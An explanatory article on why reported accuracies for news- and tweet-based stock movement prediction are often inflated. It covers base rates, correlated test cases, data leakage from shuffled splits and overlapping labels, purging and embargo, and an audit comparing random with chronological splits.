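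| TSLDA, an earlier topic model | 562 | 545 | 54.07% | 0.065 |

HAN, the most accurate of the older methods in the comparison, predicted the same class in all but two cases, and one version of StockNet did so in all but one. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether that class was "up" or "down", because swapping the two classes changes neither the accuracy nor the MCC.

The full version of StockNet predicted the rarer class 124 times and was right 66 times, compared with about 53 expected from random choice. That is some evidence of skill, but it gives only eight more correct answers than always predicting the more common class.

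### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

In 1992 the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann proposed a test that compares a model's accuracy with *A*<sub>0</sub> instead of 50%:

$$PT = \frac{A - A_0}{\sqrt{V(A) - V(A_0)}}$$

Here *A* is the observed accuracy. *V*(*A*) is the variance it would have without skill, *A*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>)/*n* for *n* cases. The second variance allows for the fact that *p* and *q* are themselves estimates from the same cases, and apart from a negligible term it is

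$$V(A_0) = \frac{(2p-1)^2\,q(1-q) + (2q-1)^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

If the model has no skill and the cases are independent, *PT* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 would occur about 5% of the time.

For the full StockNet, *p* is 0.574 and *q* is 0.877, counting the more common class as "up", so accuracy without skill is 55.6%. The model beat this by 2.6 percentage points, and dividing by the denominator of 1.02 points gives a *PT* of 2.57. A model without skill would do that well about once in 200 attempts. Tested against a coin toss, the same 587 correct answers are 5.2 standard errors above 50%, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million attempts. Most of the difference between the two results comes from how often the model predicts the more common class.

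In large samples, *PT* is close to the MCC multiplied by the square root of the number of cases. For StockNet, 0.0808 × √1,008 is also 2.57. This approximation is a quick check for any paper that reports an MCC and a test size, but it assumes the cases are independent.

### Stocks that move together

The 88 stocks share the market's daily moves, so cases from the same day are not independent. The standard error has to allow for the correlation between them.

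The usual correction needs the correlation ρ between being right about one stock and being right about another on the same day. If each day has *m* cases, the standard error of the accuracy *A* becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The published scores don't give ρ, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the daily returns of two large US companies have a correlation of 0.3. If the returns are normally distributed, the correlation between their directions is about 0.19. A model that always made the same call for both stocks would also have a ρ of about 0.19. StockNet sometimes made different calls, and its 88%/12% mix of calls lowers ρ to about 0.11. The table uses 0.1 and assumes that the cases are spread evenly over the 64 days.

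| Test cases | Cases per day | Standard error if independent | Standard error with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,720, as listed | 58 | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,008, as scored | 16 | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |

If the 3,720 cases were independent, 58.23% accuracy would be ten standard errors above 50%. Allowing for stocks that move together on the same day reduces this to about four. With the same allowance and only 1,008 cases, it is 3.4, which is still clearly better than a coin toss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 63%, with the 57.44% base rate near the middle. Correcting for shared days also lowers *PT* from 2.57 to about 1.6, a value that a model without skill would reach roughly one time in 20.

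Adding more stocks would help little. With a ρ of 0.1, 64 days provide no more information than 640 independent cases, however many stocks the test includes. A longer test period would help much more.

The results of two simple trading rules suggest that the naive standard error is too small. *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used the same dates and return thresholds to test one rule that follows the trend of the last ten days and another that expects prices to return to their 30-day average. Neither rule involves any training, and their accuracies were 47.01% and 46.21%. If the test had 3,720 independent cases, both results would be more than three standard errors below 50%. When the standard error accounts for stocks sharing the same days, both are within two standard errors of 50%. Reversing the second rule would have given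 an MCC of 0.078, almost the same as StockNet's, but nobody could have known in advance to reverse it.

### Eight years on one test period

Feng and colleagues later reported 57.20%, averaged over five runs, with Adv-ALSTM, a network that uses only prices and is trained to give stable answers when its internal values change slightly. Other papers give lower scores for the same model. *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Contrastive Loss for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Wu, Gattami and Flierl, 2020) lists it at 55.25% and reports 56.06% for its own method. *Opening-Price Shortcut in Stock Prediction* (Fang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) lists Adv-ALSTM at 52.75%. This 4.5-point spread for one model is larger than most of the improvements reported on this benchmark.

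The most recent scores also include those from *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (Albada and Sonola, 2025), which replaces StockNet's text component with a language model trained on tweets.

| Model | Accuracy | MCC | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-ALSTM | 57.20% | 0.148 | Feng and colleagues |
| Contrastive method | 56.06% | 0.120 | Wu and colleagues |
| MAN-SF | 60.5% | 0.195 | Albada and Sonola |
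| BERTweet, highest accuracy | 56.91% | 0.086 | Albada and Sonola |
| BERTweet, highest MCC | 48.34% | 0.111 | Albada and Sonola |
| CMIN | 62.69% | 0.209 | Fang and colleagues |
| CausalStock | 63.42% | 0.217 | Fang and colleagues |
| MagicNet | 63.74% | 0.231 | Fang and colleagues |
| LLMFactor | 65.81% | 0.228 | Fang and colleagues |
| COPE | 75.11% | 0.500 | Fang and colleagues |

COPE scored its 75% on a different task. The model sees the target day's opening price, while the label still compares that day's close with the previous close. If Halden opens on Wednesday 4% above Tuesday's close, it will probably also end the day above Tuesday's close. A standard transformer network with the same information scored 73.05%, and its prediction matched the direction of the opening price 97.4% of the time. Fang and colleagues call this the opening-price shortcut and designed COPE to rely on it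 less. They also drop only days with moves smaller than 0.3%.

Some of the other scores are not comparable either. Fang and colleagues say they recomputed the older results under one set of rules, but their accuracies for StockNet and HAN match the 2018 figures to the second decimal place. On test data with StockNet's base rate of 57.44%, LLMFactor's MCC of 0.228 would limit its accuracy to 63.5%. Its reported accuracy is 65.81%, so it must come from a different set of cases, unless the two scores come from different runs.

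The two BERTweet rows show how much the choice of measure matters. A positive MCC with an accuracy below 50% requires unbalanced classes and a model that mostly predicts the rarer one. Albada and Sonola describe their MCC of 0.111 as the highest on this dataset without outside data or synthetic samples, but the model that achieved it was wrong more often than right. Their most accurate model, at 56.91%, would be less accurate than always predicting the more common class if its test cases had the same balance as StockNet's.

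### Choosing models on the test data

Albada and Sonola searched broadly over model settings and list test accuracies for 13 of them, ranging from 48.3% to 56.9%. Wu and colleagues compare five ways of summarising the price history and get test accuracies between 51.2% and 56.1%, the highest from the version they propose. When they trained a similar network directly on the labels, it was right about 81% of the time on the training data and 50.19% on the test data, which shows how readily such models learn noise.

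Xu and Cohen tried seven values of α in two versions of StockNet. The full version's accuracy ranged from 54.27% to 58.23%. They say they chose α on the validation data, but in both versions the reported value also gave the best test accuracy. If the validation and test results were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 49. The match may mean that the same values of α worked best in both the validation and test periods.

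The problem grows when many teams share one test period. Suppose 20 teams build models that all have a true accuracy of 55%, and each test score has a standard error of 2.4 points. If their errors were independent, the best score would average

$$55\% + 1.87 \times 2.4\% \approx 59.5\%$$

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. Real models tested on the same days share much of their luck. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the expected best score drops to about 57.2%. That is still a gain of more than two points from choosing the winner, and no team needs to have misused the test data. A team whose model scores badly may not publish it, and the next team will start from the design that scored best.

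Selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 58% to nearly 66%, so some of the later models may be better. But the gains largely disappear in the results Fang and colleagues list for CMIN-US, another dataset of US stocks. CMIN scores 53.43%, CausalStock 54.64% and MagicNet 55.12%, each more than eight points below its score on the StockNet data. Their MCCs fall from above 0.2 to between 0.046 and 0.086. LLMFactor holds up better, at 61.71%.

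LLMFactor uses a large language model, whose training data may have included the prices it was tested on. Prices from 2015 long predate the training cutoff of current language models. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts by language models, found inflated stock accuracy on dates before the cutoff and attributes it to contamination. The StockNet data are still used to test language models. FinLLM Leaderboard's *ACL18* offers 27,053 test cases, and *English Evaluation Dataset* turns the data into rise-or-fall questions that include the ticker and the date. A model that had memorized how a company's shares moved that week could answer without the tweets.

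### Later dates and another market

Data from new dates avoids the problem of repeated use. For *ALERTA-Net*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) collected about 7.8 million tweets on 41 large US companies from June 2020 to June 2023. Like Xu and Cohen, they dropped moves of less than about half a percent. Their best model, which also used economic data and Google searches, reached 52.38% accuracy with an MCC of 0.052. The version that relied only on the mood of the tweets scored 49.52%. The stocks and methods differ from StockNet's, so this is not a replication, but it gives no sign that tweets can predict direction with close to 60% accuracy.

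Zou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Astock*, tested StockNet on later data. They rebuilt it to read Chinese company news and trained it on news from July 2018 to December 2020. They ranked the news by the return that followed and kept the top, middle and bottom fifths as three classes. This drops 40% of the cases based on their outcome and lowers the score expected from guessing to about 33%. On news from January to November 2021, StockNet scored 44.35%, slightly below the 46.72% it scored on a random split of the earlier period.

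Those figures are not comparable with 58.23%, because the task has three classes and uses a different market and type of text. They do suggest that the model learned something, because its average hit rate across the three classes in 2021 was 45.42%, and always predicting the same class would score 33.3% whatever the base rates. But when Zou and colleagues simulated trading on the 2021 predictions, StockNet lost 22.42% on an annualised basis, while the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 9.34%.

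## Reuters and Bloomberg headlines: shuffled samples and overlapping labels

Xu and Cohen tested StockNet only on dates that came after its training data. Villamil, Salman and colleagues shuffled their samples instead in *Improved Stock Price Movement Classification Using News Articles* (2023). Their neural network used headlines from 2006 to 2013 to predict the daily direction of 50 US stocks. It was right 80.7% of the time, about 12 percentage points above the best earlier result they cite. They credit the result to regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data.

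Another possible explanation is the shuffling. Each trading day has about 18 samples, so a test sample has on average about ten others from the same day in the training data. Those ten share its news and the day's market-wide move.

### From 200 headlines a day to one direction

The Reuters and Bloomberg dataset is a public collection of about 550,000 articles from October 2006 to November 2013. It covers 1,794 trading days and averages about 210 articles a day. Villamil and colleagues used only the headlines and chose 50 stocks that each appear in at least 100 articles.

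Their program turns each headline into two lists of numbers, one based on its individual words and one that summarises its meaning in context. Each stock has its own list of numbers, called a "stock embedding". The program compares this with the word-based list to measure how relevant the headline is to that stock, then averages the day's meaning summaries, giving more weight to the more relevant headlines. A single network takes five of these daily averages as input and handles all 50 stocks.

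The five-day window applies only to the news. The direction label is the sign of the price change from one day's close to the next. Villamil and colleagues discarded days when a stock hardly moved, which left 32,204 samples, each for one stock on one day. The more common label, "up", had a base rate of about 55%.

### Same-day news and earlier news

The 80.7% is for a task the paper calls "classification", in which the input includes news from the day of the price change. According to the paper, it was not possible to tell whether an article or the price move came first. A headline reporting that a share had jumped would reveal the answer, so this task measures how well the network can work out a day's price change from that day's news, and a trader could not have used its answers.

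The paper also reports a "prediction" test, in which the news stops the day before the price change. The network still scored 76.5% (MCC 0.557) without the most useful day of news. Villamil and colleagues suggest that their results may be inconsistent with the efficient market hypothesis.

People have done much worse with fresher news. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which participants saw the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* before betting on the direction of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. They were right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. The tasks differ, since one front page contains much less than 200 headlines and the participants were betting on an index. Still, an accuracy of 76.5% from older news is a reason to examine the test closely.

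### Ten training samples from the same day

For each run, Villamil and colleagues shuffled the 32,204 samples and put 60% in the training data, 20% in the validation data and 20% in the test data. They averaged the main result over ten runs. Because they shuffled individual samples, different stocks from the same day could end up in different parts. The expected overlap follows from the published totals:

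$$\frac{32{,}204}{1{,}794} \approx 18 \text{ samples per day}, \qquad (18 - 1) \times 0.6 \approx 10$$

This average assumes that every day has the same number of samples. If some days have more than others, the average test sample has more than ten companions, because days with more samples also contribute more test samples.

The network's design lets it use these same-day training samples to predict the test sample. The inputs for two stocks on the same day are weighted averages of the same 200 or so headlines, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble inputs from another month. If seven of the ten training samples for a date have the label "down", the network can learn to associate inputs like these with "down" and apply that label to the test sample, without learning what any of the headlines mean.

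Earlier news also identifies the date. All the "prediction" samples for a given Thursday contain news up to Wednesday, so the network can group them and learn which way most stocks went on Thursday. This would explain why removing the day's own news reduced accuracy so little.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose returns are normally distributed, one market-wide factor accounts for all the correlation between stocks, and the researcher drops the smallest third of the moves. A program that ignores the news and gives each test sample the majority label of ten training samples from the same day would be right about 73% of the time if the returns of any two stocks have a correlation of 0.3, and about 82% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. Correlations between stocks tend to rise in a crisis, and the dataset includes 2008.

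The paper describes the split but gives no result with the dates kept apart, so the network's use of this shortcut is an inference. A rerun that assigned whole dates to training, validation or test data would show how much the shared days contributed to accuracy, and a chronological split would then show how well the network forecasts. Gui suspects that shuffling before the split also inflated the results of some studies that report accuracies of 80 to 90%.

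### How the older studies split their data

Villamil and colleagues compare their 80.7% with two earlier results, 68.8% and 65.1%. Both come from studies that kept their test dates out of the training data.

The 68.8% comes from *Stock Embeddings Acquired from News Articles and Price History* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2020), whose design Villamil and colleagues extended. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also split their data randomly 60/20/20 and averaged ten runs, but they kept all samples from the same date in the same part. This prevented the network from learning a test day's direction from other stocks, but it could still train on later dates. Like Villamil and colleagues, they used same-day news and dropped small moves. They chose this task because they considered real prediction too hard and wanted to measure how well the model interpreted the news.

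The 65.1% comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning for Event-Driven Stock Prediction*. They trained on news up to 18 June 2012, used the next eight months for validation and tested on 22 February to 21 November 2013. The 65.1% is their validation result for the S&P 500 index, although Villamil and colleagues list it as a test result. On the test data, Ding and colleagues report 64.21% for the index and 65.48% for individual stocks.

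| Study | News in the input | Division of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villamil and colleagues | Up to and including the day | Shuffled samples, shared dates | 80.7% |
| Villamil and colleagues | Up to the day before | Apparently the same | 76.5% |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | Up to and including the day | Shuffled dates, none shared | 68.8% |
| Ding and colleagues, index | Up to the day before | Chronological | 64.2% |
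| Ding and colleagues, stocks | Up to the day before | Chronological | 65.5% |

The most telling result is that a network given only older news scored 76.5%, while one given the day's own news scored 68.8%. If both tests were fair, the newer network would have to be good enough to more than make up for the missing day. Shared dates are a simpler explanation, but the table cannot prove it because the networks and the number of samples also differ. Du and Tanaka-Ishii kept about 1,200 samples per stock, or 60,000 in total, while Villamil and colleagues had about half as many and do not explain the difference.

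The results of Ding and colleagues also need careful interpretation, despite the chronological split. Their test period had about 190 trading days, so the 95% confidence interval for their 64.21% accuracy on the index runs from about 57% to 71%. They do not report the base rate. Their MCC of 0.40 for the index is high for that accuracy, and is possible only if about nine in ten of the model's errors were of the same kind.

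### What the authors' own checks can rule out

Villamil and colleagues support their explanation by removing parts of the network one at a time. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.4% without batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network during training. It fell to 77.0% without label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. Removing dropout or weight decay, two other forms of regularisation, changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

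These tests show that two of the techniques raise accuracy on shuffled data. In every version, however, the training and test sets shared dates, so a technique could raise the score by helping the network recognise a day. Even the version without batch normalisation and dropout scored 74.3%, more than five points above Du and Tanaka-Ishii's result. The small spread between runs, a standard deviation of about one point, doesn't rule out leakage, because every shuffle creates the same overlap.

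As another check, Villamil and colleagues added random noise to the stock embeddings, which Du and Tanaka-Ishii had already trained on the same dataset. The noise had a standard deviation one fifth that of the embeddings, and accuracy was 81.1%. With so little noise, the embeddings still have a correlation of about 0.98 with the originals, so any leaked information would have survived. The embeddings probably leak little, though, because one short list of numbers per stock cannot hold the direction of many individual days.

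For a third check, Villamil (2022), in a master's report also titled *Improved Stock Price Movement Classification Using News Articles*, gives each network the inputs intended for the other. The classification network scored 45.2% on the prediction inputs, and the prediction network scored 45.3% on the classification inputs. The report presents this check as evidence "that there is no data leak".

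This check does not show whether a classification network memorised dates or learned to interpret same-day news, because either kind of network would fail it. The prediction input for a Thursday ends with Wednesday's news, so it looks like the classification input for Wednesday. A network that had memorised dates would therefore output Wednesday's direction, which is almost no guide to Thursday's. A network that had learned to interpret same-day news would fail because the input lacks Thursday's news.

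The two low accuracies come with MCCs of 0.496 and 0.407. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong, because the MCC cannot exceed 0.29 when accuracy is about 45%, whatever the class balance.

### Five-day labels on a random walk

Putting all headlines from the same date in either the training set or the test set prevents the same-day leak when each label covers one day. With a longer horizon, labels from different dates can share some of the same price changes, so a random split of whole dates leaks again.

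A stock whose daily returns are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero follows a Gaussian random walk without drift, and nothing can predict its direction. Each date can be given a label based on the return over the next five trading days, from close to close. In March 2025, for example, the label for Monday the 3rd covers the returns of the 4th, 5th, 6th, 7th and 10th, and the label for Tuesday the 4th covers the 5th, 6th, 7th, 10th and 11th. The two labels share four of their five days.

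If each daily return has variance σ², a five-day return has variance 5σ², and the four shared days give the two returns a covariance of 4σ². Their correlation is therefore 4σ² / 5σ² = 0.8. For two normal variables with a mean of zero and a correlation of ρ, the probability of having the same sign is

$$P(\text{same sign}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.8, this is 79.5%. The agreement fades as the dates move apart:

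| Trading days between the two dates | Shared days | Correlation of returns | Labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 79.5% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 70.5% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 63.1% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 56.4% |
| 5 or more | none | 0 | 50.0% |

Under a random split, a program can score well by copying the label of the day before or after. If 60% of dates are in the training data, a test date has an 84% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours there. Copying the label of the nearest training date gives overall accuracy of about 78% on a series that nobody can forecast.

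A real classifier can in effect copy labels from neighbouring dates if their inputs are similar. News coverage of an event lasts for days, and five-day news windows for neighbouring dates share four days of headlines. López de Prado (2017) notes in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* that when both inputs and labels change slowly, a classifier trained on one date is more likely to be right about the next, even if its inputs are irrelevant. He compares overlapping labels to a laboratory accident in which someone spills blood from each tube into the next nine, making it hard to tell which patient's habits explain which result.

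### Why 250 tests can be worth only 66

A chronological split with a gap prevents the copying, but overlapping labels also make the test results correlated with each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent results would.

A program that always predicts "up" might be tested every trading day for a year, on 250 five-day labels. A good week for the stock would then produce several correct answers in a row, all largely because of the same price rises.

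When results are correlated over time, the variance of their average is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) \approx \frac{v}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho_d\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tests, *v* is the variance of a single result, scored as 1 or 0, and ρ<sub>d</sub> is the correlation between results *d* days apart. Li uses the same formula to work out what a small test set costs in precision. For a constant forecast, ρ<sub>d</sub> is the correlation between the signs of two labels. On a random walk without drift, that is twice the probability of agreement minus 1:

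$$\rho_d = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{5-d}{5}\right)$$

For one to four days apart, the values are 0.590, 0.410, 0.262 and 0.128, and beyond that they are zero. They add up to 1.39, so the factor in brackets is 1 + 2 × 1.39 = 3.78. The 250 tests therefore contain as much information as 250 / 3.78, or about 66, independent ones. This is a little higher than the 50 non-overlapping weeks because the signs are less strongly correlated than the returns.

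If the program gets 140 of the 250 right, it scores 56%. If the tests were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the score would be 1.9 standard errors above 50%. The correct standard error is about 6.1 points, which puts the score about one standard error above 50%. If prices followed a random walk, the program would score at least 56% about one time in six.

The factor of 3.8 applies to a forecast that never changes. If a model without skill predicted "up" or "down" at random each day, its results would be uncorrelated even though the labels overlap, and the factor would be 1. Most text models probably fall in between, because the news they use changes gradually. If a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 when they are one day apart, 0.25 when they are two days apart and so on, the factor is about 1.9. The correlation between stocks on the same day, which widened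 the margin of error for StockNet, widens it further here.

The simplest remedy is to test only every fifth trading day, which gives 50 independent results from the year. Using all 250 days gives a slightly more precise estimate, provided the standard error accounts for the overlap.

### Purging and embargo, date by date

Purging and embargo deal with the leak between training and test data. For example, with the same five-day labels in March 2025, the test period could be the week of 10 to 14 March. All data before and after that week would then be available for training.

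| Sample dates | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 March | Training | The last label ends at the close on 10 March, where the first test label starts |
| 4 to 7 March | Purge | These labels include price changes from 11 March or later |
| 10 to 14 March | Test | These labels cover 11 to 21 March |
| 17 to 20 March | Purge | These labels include price changes from 21 March or earlier |
| 21, 24 and 25 March | Embargo | Extra gap after the test |
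| From 26 March | Training | These samples lie beyond the gap |

The researcher first writes down the period that each label covers. The test labels together cover the returns of 11 to 21 March. Purging then removes every training sample whose label includes any of those returns. These samples come from the four dates before the test week and the four after it.

The embargo removes a few more training dates after the test period. López de Prado recommends it because the inputs change slowly, so a sample from just after the test period can still resemble the test samples. He suggests an embargo of about 1% of the dataset, or three days for 300 trading days. He sees no need for one before the test, since a forecaster would already have had the information in those earlier samples. A chronological split has no training data after the test, so it needs only the purge before the test.

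Purging works well only if the test dates form long blocks. If a researcher picks 20% of dates at random for testing, the purge keeps a training date only when none of the eight dates within four trading days of it is a test date. The probability of that is 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%, so the purge would delete about five sixths of the training data. It would delete an even larger share of Villamil and colleagues' shuffled samples. Samples from the same day have identical label periods, so the purge would keep a training sample only if none of the 17 others from the same day was in the test data, which has a probability of about 2%.

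### Tests on simulated data

Li measured the leak on 3,000 days of simulated returns that were pure noise. Each label covered 20 days, and the inputs were four moving averages of past returns. For each prediction, the model found the training case with the most similar inputs and copied its label. The score was the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which should have been zero.

With shuffled five-fold cross-validation, the correlation was 0.32. When Li used five consecutive blocks instead, the correlation fell to 0.004, although the model trained on just as much future data. In the blocked version, only about 5% of test dates were close enough to the edge of a block for their labels to overlap with training labels.

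Li also removed all training data within a set distance of each test date and gradually widened the gap. The correlation was 0.34 with no gap, 0.13 with two days removed on each side, 0.04 with six and 0.01 with ten. It was practically zero from 14 days on. The leak disappeared before the gap reached the full 20 days because the most similar training case was often further away than the gap required.

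Unlike real markets, these simulations have the same statistical behaviour throughout. As Li points out, a gap removes the short-range overlap, but the model has still trained on the conditions that followed the test period. For example, a news classifier trained on articles from 2009 can learn which banks failed in the crisis and apply that to headlines from early 2008. Purging a few weeks around the test period would not prevent this.

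*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) acknowledges this limit. The researchers purged five days of data on each side of every test period, but some test periods still came before the training data. For some analyses, they therefore trained on an earlier interval and tested on a later one.

López de Prado is less worried about training on later data. He argues that if it gave models an unfair advantage, tests run backwards through time would systematically beat tests run forwards, and he says they do not. He objects to walk-forward tests mainly because they cover only one sequence of events, which makes them easy to overfit. He proposes combinatorial purged cross-validation, which divides the data into blocks and tests the model on every combination of a given number of blocks. With six blocks, testing on two at a time gives 15 splits, and he recombines their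 results into five complete backtests.

*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which purged cross-validation was better at limiting overfitting, but adds that walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. The case for walk-forward testing is stronger for news classifiers than López de Prado suggests, because a model trained on later text can learn the outcomes of earlier events. Purged cross-validation is still useful for choosing between models before a final chronological test.

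Purging and an embargo do not correct the standard error for overlapping test labels. They also do not fix wrong timestamps or prevent leakage from a language model pretrained on later news.

### Three-day labels on 965,375 articles

Kirtac and Germano (WASSA workshop, 2024), in *Enhanced Financial Sentiment Analysis and Trading Strategy Development Using Large Language Models*, combine overlapping labels with a random split on a much larger dataset. It contains 965,375 articles about US companies from January 2010 to June 2023. Their best model, an adapted version of the language model OPT, predicted direction with 74.4% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a traditional finance dictionary that scores positive and negative words.

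The label is the sign of the stock's return minus the market's, summed over the publication day and the two days after it. Kirtac and Germano randomly drew 20% of the articles for testing, then 20% of the remainder for validation. They report a training set of 193,070 articles, but those proportions would leave about 618,000 for training. The reported number is almost exactly 20% of the total, so it may be the size of the test set.

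The paper does not mention separating dates or companies between the training and test sets, or purging. Two articles about the same company on the same day have the same label, and the labels of articles one trading day apart share two of their three days. If prices follow a random walk, labels with that much overlap agree 73% of the time. Kirtac and Germano removed articles that closely resembled another from the previous 20 days, which limits leakage from near-copies, but different articles about the same event could remain. Subtracting the market's return also removes most of the market-wide move that the stocks in Villamil and colleagues' data shared.

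The label also has a timing problem because it covers the whole day of publication. An article that appears at 3 p.m. gets a label based partly on price changes from that morning. This may matter more than the random split for FinBERT, a language model for financial text that scored 72.2%. According to one passage of the paper, FinBERT needed no further training. If so, it did not learn from the training labels, and the random split could not have raised its score. But another passage lists FinBERT among the models trained on the paper's news data, so it is unclear which account is correct.

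Kirtac and Germano also tested whether the models' scores predict the next day's return, and found a statistically significant link for OPT. That regression uses all 965,375 articles, including the ones they had trained OPT on. The training labels already contained the next day's return, so the link is not evidence that OPT can forecast returns on new data.

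## Random against chronological splits: an audit of 49,799 news articles

The network that scored 80.7% on shuffled headlines was never tested on a chronological split, so nobody knows how much the shuffling raised its score. In August 2026, Xue and colleagues published an audit that tested 15 combinations of inputs and models on both random and chronological splits. Fourteen had a higher MCC on the random splits. On the chronological split, none had an MCC above 0.064, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 53%.

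One type of news, mergers and acquisitions, had a higher MCC, 0.138, under the chronological split. This result is much less certain than the gap between the random and chronological splits, because the MCC halved when the model received two more months of training data, and the same method found nothing in older US news.

### One chronological test and ten random ones

The corpus contains 56,409 articles about companies on 64 stock exchanges. They date from May 2020 to August 2025, but 81% are from 2025. Xue and colleagues dropped articles with a neutral or near-zero return, which left 49,799. As with StockNet, this filter selects articles by their outcome, but it removed only 12%. The label is the direction of the share price over one trading day, and 55 to 57% of the labels are "up".

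For the chronological test, Xue and colleagues trained the models on the 21,654 articles from before 1 April 2025, validated them on the 10,866 from April and May, and tested them on the 17,279 from June onwards. For the random tests, they drew training, validation and test sets of the same sizes from the whole corpus, usually ten times, and averaged the scores.

The simplest inputs are TF-IDF scores, which are word counts weighted toward words found in few articles. Some versions use only the title, while others add the body of the article and 31 other features. Another group replaces the word counts with numerical summaries from a language model, either FinBERT or the smaller, general-purpose MiniLM.

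Three kinds of classifier turn these inputs into predictions: logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In the "frozen" versions of FinBERT, only the classifier learns from the training articles, while fine-tuning also adjusts the language model.

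| Inputs and model | Random MCC | Chronological MCC | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title words, logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 1.6 |
| Title words, random forest | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 1.9 |
| Title and body words, random forest | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 3.3 |
| Words and 31 features, random forest | 0.157 | 0.032 | 0.125 | 4.9 |
| Words and 31 features, gradient boosting | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 6.5 |
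| MiniLM, random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 5.4 |
| FinBERT frozen, logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| FinBERT frozen, random forest | 0.154 | 0.051 | 0.103 | 3.0 |
| FinBERT fine-tuned, larger random training set | 0.174 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 2.7 |
| FinBERT fine-tuned, matched sizes | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 1.75 |

The one exception to the pattern, gradient boosting on title words, scored 0.026 on random splits and 0.029 on the chronological one.

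Seven of the eight authors work at Predictive Labs Ltd, which may have a commercial interest in news that predicts prices. However, most of their results go against that interest, and they have released their data and code.

### Why flexible models gain most

The word-count models in the table use only 50 terms. Logistic regression gives each term a single weight, fitted to all 21,654 training articles. If most shares fell on one Tuesday, the model can barely store that fact, because the words in that day's headlines also appear on hundreds of other days.

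A random forest can divide articles far more finely. The forests in the audit have 200 trees, each up to 15 yes-or-no questions deep, so a single tree can sort articles into as many as 32,768 groups. A group can contain as few as two training articles. If a test article lands in a small group with a training article about the same event, the tree gives it that article's label.

A random split puts many such reports in the training set. The test data for June to August 2025 contain about 320 articles per trading day. Since the random training set takes 43% of the corpus, it includes on average about 140 articles from the same day as a test article from that period.

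Extra inputs make the matching reports easier to find. With title words alone, the random forest had an MCC of 0.045 on the random split. Adding the body text raised this to 0.106, and adding 31 further features raised it to 0.157. The same additions raised the chronological-split MCC only from 0.024 to 0.032, so the extra inputs helped almost exclusively when the training data included news from the test dates.

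The two frozen FinBERT rows are the best evidence that the classifier's flexibility matters, because their inputs are identical. The random split added 0.008 to the MCC with logistic regression and 0.103 with a random forest.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found the same pattern with leaks of a known size. He copied 5 to 30% of the test cases into the training data on up to 2,047 datasets, most of them unrelated to finance. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Copying 5% of the cases raised AUC by 0.011 more for unrestricted decision trees than for logistic regression, and copying 30% raised it by 0.064 more.

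Random splits can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong model. Among the audit's size-matched tests, MiniLM with a random forest had the highest random-split MCC, 0.178, but on later articles it scored only 0.033, about half the score of frozen FinBERT with logistic regression. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a Canadian coast guard ship. Switching from random to chronological splits reversed the ranking of the two model families, and the tree-based models' performance fell most.

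### Ratios with a denominator near zero

Xue and colleagues summarise each comparison with an audit ratio:

$$\text{audit ratio} = \frac{\text{average MCC on random splits}}{\text{MCC on the chronological split}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the random split made no difference. But most of the chronological MCCs are close to zero, so a small change in the denominator changes the ratio a lot.

Gradient boosting with all the inputs has the highest ratio in the table, 6.5, with a chronological MCC of 0.012. If the 17,279 articles were independent, the standard error of an MCC near zero would be about 1/√17,279, or 0.008. Raising the chronological MCC by one standard error, to 0.020, lowers the ratio to 3.8, and reducing it to 0.004 raises the ratio to 19. Over the same range, the difference between the random-split and chronological MCCs changes only from 0.056 to 0.072. The true uncertainty is larger,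 because articles from the same day share market moves.

The ratio can also rank models misleadingly. MiniLM with a random forest has a lower ratio than gradient boosting (5.4 against 6.5), but the random split raised its MCC by more than twice as much.

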